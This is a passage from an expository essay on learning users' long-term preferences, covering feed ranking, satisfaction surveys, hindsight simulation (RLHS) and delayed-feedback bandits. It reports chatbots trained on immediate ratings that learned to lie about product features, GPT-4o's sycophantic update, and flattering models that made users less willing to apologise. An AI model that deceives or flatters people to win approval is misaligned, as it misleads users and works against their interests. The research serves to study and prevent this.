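where r(b) is the value of the item she really wants and r(a) is the value of the tempting one. Here she must look more than ten interactions ahead. If the singer's songs were worth only 5, looking more than two ahead would be enough. A feed is therefore hardest to steer when the temptation is almost as good as the alternative, although in that case the user also loses least by giving in.

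Giving users a signal that takes a little effort to send can make steering easier. If the service adds a button for showing disinterest, the user can make her point by pressing it and still play the singer some of the time. If the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm ones and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.5, the horizon she needs falls from ten interactions to six.

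These formulas apply when other users' habits have made the tempting item the default. They also assume that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, and Shirali did not test them on people. The horizon in the formulas is a number of interactions, so a user who looks ahead ten short videos may be looking ahead only a few minutes. If users do behave strategically, their behaviour is harder to interpret, since someone may skip a song because she likes it too much.

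### What Twitter users said about their timelines

In a study later published in PNAS Nexus, Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter had ranked for each user, while an overlay hid them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

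A timeline may be full of angry posts because the user chose to follow angry people. The comparison with followed accounts matters because that choice can't explain any difference between the ranked and chronological timelines.

Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter had ranked for them, rating them 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets in the chronological timeline. One standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings in the chronological timeline. For political tweets, participants rated Twitter's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. Engagement ranking had much larger effects on the tone of the posts. It raised expressed anger by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. It also raised partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents by 0.24 each, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

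Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-ranked timeline. The political posts it selected were ones people said they wanted less, but people slightly preferred its selection of tweets as a whole, so engagement does provide some information about what people want.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's ranking chose, and they made readers happier. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side also fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A system that learned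 these stated preferences well would therefore show people less of what their opponents think.

The shift toward the reader's own side may be smaller on a real platform. The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, and this pool may have included few civil tweets from opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

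### Replies and values

Later research on X went beyond single posts to people's general values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. Each user filled in a questionnaire covering 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from the "For You" feed, which X ranks. The researchers compared the values expressed in the posts with the values each user reported.

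People generally followed accounts that matched their values, but of the posts available to show them, X was more likely to promote those that conflicted with their values. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein traced much of the mismatch to replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values but often replied to ones that offended them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet they seemed to have an outsized influence on what X showed next. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but the researchers could not determine why.

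The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that X's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". He said that giving much more weight to predicted replies to friends had cut it by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X greatly reduced ragebait by changing how it used a signal it already had, without waiting longer for feedback.

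Replies also count against the idea that quick signals mislead because they are quick. Writing a reply takes longer than tapping "like", yet likes were the better guide to people's values. The reason for replying matters here, because a reply can express agreement or fury, and a system that counts both as interest will be badly wrong about some users.

People may want to see posts that conflict with their values, either to find out what their opponents are saying or because they enjoy arguing with them. Epstein worries that ranking by values could create "value echo chambers". Some of the same researchers have built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, but Epstein doesn't regard it as a cure-all, according to Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested controls of this kind in experiments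 with 141 and 250 people. Users could shape their feeds by setting weights on the values they wanted to see, and the resulting feeds reflected those values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

### Answers that take seconds

The stated preferences compared with engagement are mostly short-horizon too, so the gap between them doesn't show that long-horizon preferences are hard to learn. Milli and colleagues' participants judged each tweet as they read it, saying whether they wanted to see similar tweets. Their answers took seconds, as clicks do, and concerned the same kind of post. Because the delay is about the same for both signals, it can't explain why they differ. The difference is that a click records what someone did, while answering a survey requires them to stop and judge.

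Stopping to judge does take some reflection, and the time a person spends reflecting is one sense of "horizon". But if a few seconds of thought can change the answer, researchers can get the new answer by asking the question, without waiting months.

A quick answer can still express a long-term concern. Someone might give a gossip video a low rating because she wants to become better informed over the years, and people may hold many of the values in Epstein and colleagues' questionnaire for decades. This is the best argument for treating the gap between what people click on and what they say they want as a gap between short-term and long-term preferences. But it also implies that people can report some of their most durable preferences in a short survey, so a platform that fails to learn them may simply not have asked.

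Different questions can also produce conflicting answers. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with ones based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. "Did you enjoy it?" and "Was it time well spent?" are both questions about stated preferences, and someone can answer both right after finishing an article. A developer who replaces clicks with surveys still has to decide which question to ask.

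Another problem is that, over time, a feed can change the people whose preferences it is learning. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed raised engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that turned off ranking on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects, so the size of the effect probably depends on the platform. If a feed does change people's opinions, a survey taken after weeks of use partly measures the feed's effect on them.

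Feeds can also change the baseline they are compared against. People tend to follow accounts that appear in their timelines, so Twitter's past rankings had probably influenced even the chronological timelines that Milli and colleagues used. A one-off survey can't separate these slow effects from the preferences people had before they used Twitter.

### Training on survey answers

Platforms have begun to use survey answers in ranking, and the main obstacle they report is that they get so few. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" once they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of video views, because it interrupts people, and fewer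 than 2% of those who see it respond. That leaves at most one answer for every 10,000 views.

So few answers would have almost no effect on training if they were simply mixed in with all the clicks and watch times. Li and colleagues therefore gave them a separate set of adjustable weights within the ranking model, which the behavioural data could not overwrite. They also trained the main model to favour videos that people had called satisfying over those called unsatisfying. In a seven-day test on two parts of the service, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. Engagement and satisfaction can evidently improve together, as they do in Kleinberg and colleagues' model when content becomes more interesting without becoming more moreish.

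This kind of scarcity makes a preference harder to learn, but not impossible. If the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived for comparisons also applies to ratings, cutting ten billion relevant labels to a million would lower the best achievable gain by only about a fifth. The loss would be greater for someone with unusual tastes, because few of those million labels would help much in predicting what she wants.

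Meta similarly asks users of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matches their interests. A model trained on the answers predicted them with 71.5% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the rules Meta had used before. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Meta also reports that more users came back.

These surveys all cover short horizons. Li and colleagues say their question captures a user's immediate experience of the current video. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to measure longer-term preferences by showing people a video and then asking how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers to this question in 18 countries. Separate samples of similar size answered either the question about matching interests or one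 about whether the video had been worth their time.

Bakhshi and colleagues then predicted whether each person would return the next day. A model that used the person's past activity, that day's behaviour and details of the video was right 78% of the time. Adding the person's answer about returning raised this to 83%. For people with little history on the platform, it raised accuracy from 73% to 76%. Neither of the other questions improved the predictions significantly.

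They next trained a model to predict how people would answer the question, so that the platform could promote or demote videos that nobody had been asked about. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect. Reports of objectionable content fell by about 1.4%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

Next-day return is a very short horizon, although the paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value". Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that the horizon is short and say their results do not establish longer-run value. Two weeks is also too short to detect quality changes whose effects on use reverse over several months.

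The new question succeeded because it asked people to predict their own behaviour, and the researchers then tested their answers against that behaviour. A smoker could predict very accurately whether he will buy cigarettes tomorrow, but his answer wouldn't show that he wants to keep smoking. Asking whether a video was worth someone's time comes closer to asking for an endorsement, but it did not improve the forecast.

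Meta's question about interests failed to predict who would return, but using almost the same question to rank videos on Reels improved retention. These results are compatible. Knowing one person's opinion of one video adds little to a prediction, based on her history, of whether she will return the next day. Choosing better videos for millions of people can still make some of them slightly more likely to return.

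### What a return visit means

Retention is attractive as a measure of long-run preferences because people who come back have had time to reconsider. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to visit at all, so every visit is a small endorsement. But even in this model, retention shows only that a visit is worth more than staying away. In the table above, retention is the same whether a visit is worth 5 or 1 to the user. It falls only after the platform has removed all of a visit's value to her.

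If people return out of habit, a visit is even weaker evidence of what they want. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested for habit in a randomised experiment with American smartphone users. They paid some participants to cut down on social media for a limited period. After the payments stopped, those participants still used social media less than unpaid participants did. The services hadn't got worse for the paid group, so quality can't explain the difference. The most natural explanation is that people use social media today partly because they used it yesterday. Some participants may instead have discovered while cutting down that they preferred using it less, but then their earlier visits didn't reflect a considered preference either.

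Allcott and colleagues also gave some participants a tool for limiting their own future screen time. The tool was optional but still substantially reduced phone use, which suggests that people had been spending more time on their phones than they wanted. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. By that estimate, most use has other causes, so retention is still some evidence of what people want. But a platform can't tell from a return visit whether a self-control problem caused it.

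People may also return for reasons unrelated to habit or quality, such as having friends who use the same service. And they may stop because the service worked. If developers rewarded the study assistant for retention, it would receive less reward for helping the student pass her exam in June than for leaving her to retake it in the autumn.

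## Rating advice before its consequences are known

Someone who rates a video has already watched it, so a one-question survey in a feed can capture much of what the video was worth to her. But a student who rates a six-month study plan when she first reads it has received almost none of the benefit she wants, so her rating is partly a forecast of how those six months will go.

When a student rates a study plan before taking the exam, much of what she knows about the plan comes from the assistant that wrote it. Suppose the assistant adds a false claim that nearly everyone who follows the timetable passes. The timetable hasn't changed, but she will probably rate the plan higher. If a developer uses ratings like hers for RLHF, the assistant will learn to add such claims.

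More ratings can't fix this. The errors an assistant causes are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out across a large group the way the random errors in Gabaix and Laibson's model do.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. They cite earlier researchers who also suspected RLHF of encouraging deception, including Wen and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) and Williams and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Theoretical work from 2024 suggested that raters who can't see everything an assistant does may reward it for deceiving them. Liang and colleagues instead consider raters who see the whole conversation but can't see its consequences.

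### Foresight value and hindsight value

Their definitions start from what the person gets after the conversation ends. At each later step t, she takes an action a_t in a world whose state is s_t, and receives a reward r that depends on her preferences θ. Her utility over the N steps after the conversation ends at time k is

U = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N,

where γ is an exponential discount factor. Let EU(s, z) be the expected value of this sum if the world is in state s when the conversation ends and the person is in state of mind z. Her state of mind matters because it affects what she does next. The two values are then

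foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], where s follows the person's own beliefs after the conversation,

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], where s follows the beliefs of a world model.

A world model predicts how things will turn out. The formulas differ only in whether they use the person's beliefs or the world model's predictions, so hindsight value is still a forecast, despite its name. An assistant's answer can change what the person believes about the world, but it can't change the world model's predictions if the developer keeps it out of the model's input. The assistant then can't raise hindsight value by sounding confident.

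In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. In their scoring, buying nothing is worth 0, buying a television without the required feature is worth −1, and buying one with it is worth up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable option. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, and both values are 0.

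Now suppose the chatbot falsely says that two of the televisions have 8K resolution, and the customer is 95% sure that the chatbot is right. She expects a value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 from buying the cheaper one, so training on this foresight value rewards the lie. The hindsight value is −1, so training on it would punish the lie instead.

### Simulating the consequences

Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences of advice before asking for ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A developer could wait for the real consequences, but that would take time and mean letting people act on bad advice.

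1. A simulated customer with a particular requirement talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer decides which of three products to buy, if any.
3. The world model simulates the result, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
4. A judge reads the conversation together with the result, compares them with those from a second shop, and chooses the shop with the better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF.

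For comparison, Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots on judgements made before the result was known. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the judge and the world model. The chatbots were smaller models from the same family. The chatbots could see a table of every product's features, but the customer could not, so she had to ask.

Training on immediate judgements made customers more satisfied but left them worse off. With one small model, simulated satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. When the model was trained on judgements made with hindsight, true utility rose to 0.18. The size of the drop also depended on the training algorithm. The −0.71 came from proximal policy optimisation, which keeps generating new answers and adjusting to their scores. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of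 comparisons, lowered true utility only to −0.51. An algorithm that keeps generating new answers has more chances to find misleading ones that the judge likes.

The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot model also served as the world model, its predictions were worse, but true utility still reached 0.12. The effects also extended beyond shopping. On tests for made-up facts, a model trained with hindsight on shopping conversations alone improved its average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while the version trained on immediate judgements fell to 0.43.

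Hindsight did not penalize deception about products the customer didn't buy. In another example, the customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight called the $950 one the only suitable option. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, because the customer learns about the product she bought but not about the others. They also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals everything but is rarely available outside a simulation.

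There is also the question of how much of the future a judge needs to see. Liang and colleagues prove that if she sees N steps, the unseen remainder can change her comparison of two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. This is a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest difference there could be between the assistants. Suppose each step is a week and the judge sees 26 weeks. For someone who discounts the future by 10% a week, at most 6% of that largest difference is still to come. For someone who discounts by 1% a week, up to 76% is.

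Here a long horizon itself adds difficulty, because someone who cares about the distant future needs a longer period of hindsight. But the formula describes the worst case, in which every later week could matter as much as the early ones. If most of what the student wants depends on a single exam, a judge who sees the result has seen nearly everything that matters, even if the student cares about the distant future.

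### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant saw a list of products with hidden features and received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask the chatbot about the feature and the price before choosing a product or leaving without buying. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate judgements, and half used one trained on hindsight.

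Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 straight after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again in hindsight. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave a measure of regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
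| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those might have picked the worse one. Their hindsight ratings differed by more than a full point (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸).

Half the participants finished the whole session in under five minutes, so the two ratings were at most a few minutes apart. In that time, buyers found out whether the product had the feature, but they had no time to change their tastes or regret an impulse. The first ratings were unreliable because buyers lacked that information, and a shorter wait would not have helped. A customer who could have checked the manufacturer's specifications during the chat would have caught the lie before giving her first rating.

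The study didn't compare short delays with long ones, so it can't show that delay is harmless. Over six months, the student might forget what the assistant told her or do badly in the exam for reasons unrelated to the plan. The study shows only that immediate ratings can be badly wrong even without these problems.

It also shows that how well immediate ratings track true utility depends on the assistant being rated. People who gave the chatbot trained with hindsight higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher true utility, but there was no significant relationship for the other chatbot. A developer might therefore find that immediate ratings agree with outcomes and start training on them, but the agreement could disappear as the assistant learns what people like to hear.

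Several things limit how well these results generalize. Both chatbots learned from a simulated judge, so even the one representing RLHF was trained without human feedback. Liang and colleagues checked the judge against people in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, and its choice matched the majority's every time. But with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could still be about 75%. The participants were also shopping for things they didn't need, to meet requirements the researchers had given them.

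The most important limit is that the outcomes were easy to check. The world model only had to report whether a television had 8K resolution. For a study plan, it would have to predict whether the student will keep to the plan in February, how much she will remember and what will be on the exam. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, many-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

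Keeping the answer out of the world model's input prevents persuasive wording from influencing its predictions, but those predictions may still have systematic errors. If the world model underestimates how often students abandon demanding timetables, for example, an assistant trained against it for long enough will learn to write demanding timetables. Researchers have measured the same overoptimisation with ordinary reward models.

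### Ratings revised in everyday use

The two-week trial by Gebreegziabher and colleagues was much closer to ordinary life. Eight people rated their own chatbot conversations, which were recorded by a browser extension called BITE. It recorded 182 conversations, more than two-thirds of them about homework. Participants rated 71 of the conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

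When participants changed a rating, they usually lowered it. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 of the 71 cases, lowering it in 32. They changed their accuracy ratings 23 times, lowering them 20 times. They changed their relevance ratings most often, with 36 decreases and 18 increases. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045).

In interviews, participants described checks that led to these revisions. One had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently emailed it to colleagues, one of whom pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Some revisions were upward, as when one participant raised the ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers for a school project. Participants also described advice they hadn't rated through BITE. One had followed a recipe that looked useful at first, but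 found parts of it confusing and turned to YouTube for help.

The workplace example resembles the television example, because the participant could have looked up the policy before sending the email. The recipe example is different because it's hard to tell whether instructions are clear enough without trying to cook from them. Some delay was therefore unavoidable, but it only needed to last until the participant cooked dinner.

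These numbers are weak evidence. With five qualities tested, there is roughly a 23% chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck alone, if the tests are independent. The numbers also come from few people. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, which would give a p-value far below the actual 0.068 if they were independent judgements. This suggests that just a few people made all the changes.

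The trial also had no comparison group who rated the conversations again without a reminder of what had happened since. People may become more critical simply because they are asked twice, and one participant said that the repeated surveys had made them more wary of the chatbot's flattery. An email that resembled the earlier chat was enough to prompt a second rating, but it doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't measure how things turned out, so they can't say whether the later ratings were more accurate or only reflected hindsight bias. The trial is best read as evidence that researchers can collect ratings of this kind and that people sometimes revise them for good reasons.

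### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

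In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from that week, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

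The episode shows that a large developer can train on immediate approval and get flattery. It is often cited as proof that short-term feedback harms people's long-term interests, but it isn't a clean test of that claim because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI's account of its testing also suggests that the short horizon wasn't the only problem. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations looked good too, although none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Like the users, they had only talked to the model and hadn't seen its long-term effects, but they knew how it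 was supposed to behave and were looking for faults. OpenAI overruled them because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

So at least one quick judgement had detected the problem and another had missed it. Most of the remedies OpenAI announced don't require waiting either. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good, and decided to give more weight to its testers' impressions.

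### Approval and later effects

The customers in the television example wanted a particular feature and were wrong about whether they were getting it. Flattery can have a less obvious effect by changing how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in quarrels between people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

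They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher and were about 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. They also became more convinced that they had been right, by 25% in the live conversations and by more in the imagined disputes. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 10% lower in the live conversations and up to 28% lower in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of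 those who had read a flattering one.

A developer who trained on these quality ratings would get a more flattering chatbot. But the experiments don't show that the flattered participants later regretted it. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation and didn't follow up to see whether anyone apologised or lost a friend. They also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise rather than flattery making them less willing. And in the live conversations, nobody else had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

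Hindsight may not correct people's ratings of flattering advice. Flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, yet participants frequently called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". Someone who takes such a reply as impartial may later lose the friend she quarrelled with and conclude that the friend was unreasonable all along. If she rated the advice again then, she might still give it top marks. A customer who finds out that her television lacks 8K resolution knows that the chatbot misled her, but people who were wrong about a quarrel get no such clear evidence of it.

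Some evidence for this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. It searched real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for ones that might leave users less in charge of their own lives. The three dangers it looked for were that users might come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or let it make personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

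Sharma and colleagues checked whether users liked such conversations in a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This is only a correlation, and the researchers couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They also point out that some people may want to defer to a chatbot even after thinking it over.

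The ratings differed sharply when there were signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them, often to a partner or relative, and then returned to the chat to say that they regretted it or that it hadn't sounded like them. Conversations with signs of this kind of harm got a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. But the share was above average when users had come to believe something false, and in some cases had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret.

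Hindsight therefore corrected the ratings only when people recognised what had gone wrong. Some of the others might revise their ratings after a longer wait, but only if something happens in the meantime to change their minds. The figures also exclude anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but never returned to say so.

However, users' approval of an answer doesn't directly determine what a model learns to do. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the reward model scored highest didn't much change how common such takeovers were. Users apparently preferred these answers, while the reward model neither favoured them nor reliably discouraged them.

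Researchers can also study later effects without relying on users to notice them, by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not and then comparing the groups. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological health or well-being, although people readily followed the chatbot's personal advice, according to the title of the second paper.

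## Learning when feedback arrives late

People who rate advice in hindsight have new information, second thoughts and sometimes a false belief that came from the advice. To isolate the effect of delay, suppose the late signal is accurate and the developer only has to wait for it. For example, the student's exam grade might measure exactly what she wanted from her study plan but arrive six months later.

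Researchers study this situation with the multi-armed bandit problem. In each of T rounds, an algorithm chooses one of K options and earns a reward between 0 and 1. Each round reveals only the chosen option's reward, so the algorithm has to use some rounds to try options that may be worse. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with choosing the best single option every time. If the best of ten kinds of study plan earns 0.7 on average and another earns 0.5, each use of the 0.5 plan adds 0.2 to the regret.

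### The cost of waiting

In a stochastic bandit problem, each option has a fixed average reward, and individual rewards vary randomly around it. In an adversarial bandit problem, rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, as if an opponent had set them in advance to mislead the algorithm. When feedback arrives immediately, worst-case regret in both problems grows roughly as √(KT), where K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

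If every result arrives D rounds late, regret in a stochastic problem grows by a term of order D, as *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) and several later papers showed. Because the averages never change, an old result is as informative as a new one, so after n rounds the algorithm has about as much information as it would have after n − D rounds without delay. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) reduced the added regret to roughly D times the average gap between an option and the best one. An algorithm would incur the same regret by choosing at random until the first result arrived, and up to logarithmic factors no algorithm can do better in general.

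For adversarial problems, Joulani and colleagues ran many copies of an ordinary algorithm in rotation, so that each copy received the result of its last turn before its next one. But each copy then learns from only a small share of the rounds, and the bound on regret grows by a factor of about √D. They concluded that delay multiplies regret in these problems, but they didn't know whether this was unavoidable for bandits. Later work, which *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) summarises, showed that it is avoidable and that the best achievable rate is about √((K + D)T). Delay therefore adds a term of order √(DT), which grows more slowly than T.

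Suppose a service makes 100 decisions a day and each result takes 60 days to arrive. If it makes a million decisions in total, 6,000 of them, or 0.6%, come before the first result. If the options are on average 0.2 units of reward worse than the best one, choosing blindly for those 6,000 decisions loses about 1,200 units. In an adversarial problem, √(DT), with D = 6,000 and T = 1,000,000, is about 77,000, or just under 8% of a million, ignoring constants. But a two-month project would end before the first result arrived, so none of its decisions could be based on its own outcomes.

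At 100 decisions a day, a service would take more than 27 years to make a million decisions. A busier service would finish sooner, but it would also make more decisions while it waited for results. At 10,000 a day, it would finish in 100 days and make 600,000 of the decisions in the 60 days before any results arrived. However busy the service is, the share of decisions it makes before seeing any results equals the length of the wait divided by the length of the project.

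The added regret can stay this small even if the algorithm has no record of which decision produced which reward. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), the algorithm receives only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round, much as a doctor may see a patient improve after several treatments without knowing which one helped. If the algorithm is given the average delay, it can use one option for a long stretch, so that most of the reward arriving in that time comes from that option. It discards the results that arrive in a buffer period between these stretches. The added regret is still roughly proportional to the average delay. The method assumes that each reward comes from a single choice, but in a long task a reward often depends on several steps.

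### When tastes change during the wait

If people's tastes change, the algorithm has to wait for new feedback after every change. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, describe an extreme case in which the environment changes every D rounds, where D is the feedback delay. Each result is obsolete when it arrives, so no learning is possible. In a milder case, with a 60-day delay and tastes that shift every 90 days, a service would spend two-thirds of its time relying on results from before the latest shift. More users wouldn't help, because their results would be just as old.

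Delay can therefore cause lasting error, but only when what the assistant is learning keeps changing. A six-month wait for feedback does little harm if the best way to revise for an exam stays the same for a decade. If the exam board rewrites the syllabus every year, the same wait leaves the assistant working from old evidence for half of each year.

Old results can still be useful after a newer model replaces the assistant. A student's grade is evidence about the plan the student followed, whichever model wrote it, so it remains useful if the new model can write similar plans. The grade is much weaker evidence about kinds of plans the old model never produced.

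### Outcomes that look like failures

Much of the practical work on delay began in online advertising, where, unlike in the cases so far, it is usually unclear which results are still to come. A company wants to know which clicks lead to a purchase (a "conversion"), but a customer who hasn't bought anything after a day may buy next week or never.

*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in one benchmark dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 58.7% of conversions, such as purchases, came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period. A system that labeled a click as a failure if it hadn't led to a conversion after one day would mislabel about 41% of the eventual conversions. Waiting 30 days for the true labels would avoid these errors but leave the system badly out of date.

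If every advertisement had the same pattern of delays, these errors would lower all the estimates by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. But suppose 8% of clicks on one advertisement lead to a purchase, always on the same day, while 10% of clicks on another do, but half of those purchases come more than a day later. After a day, the measured rates are 8% and 5%, so the system will favour the first advertisement even though the second sells more per click. A study assistant trained this way would favour cramming over methods that take months to show results, whatever its users wanted.

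Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) uses a second model to predict how long conversions take. If a customer has gone longer than the predicted delay without buying, the system treats the click as a failure. If it is too early to tell, the system leaves the click out of its training data.

The reasoning is easiest to see with an exponential distribution of delays, which Chapelle's model assumes. Let p be the chance that a click ever leads to a purchase and m the average delay. If nothing has happened after e days, the chance that a purchase is still to come is

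p·exp(−e/m) / (1 − p + p·exp(−e/m)).

With p = 10% and m = 10 days, this chance is still 9.1% after one day, so a day without a purchase is almost no evidence of failure. After 30 days it falls to about 0.55%.

Such corrections work only if the delays stay predictable. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that many methods assume delays follow the same pattern in later use as in the training data. A sale can disrupt that pattern, for instance by making people buy sooner than usual.

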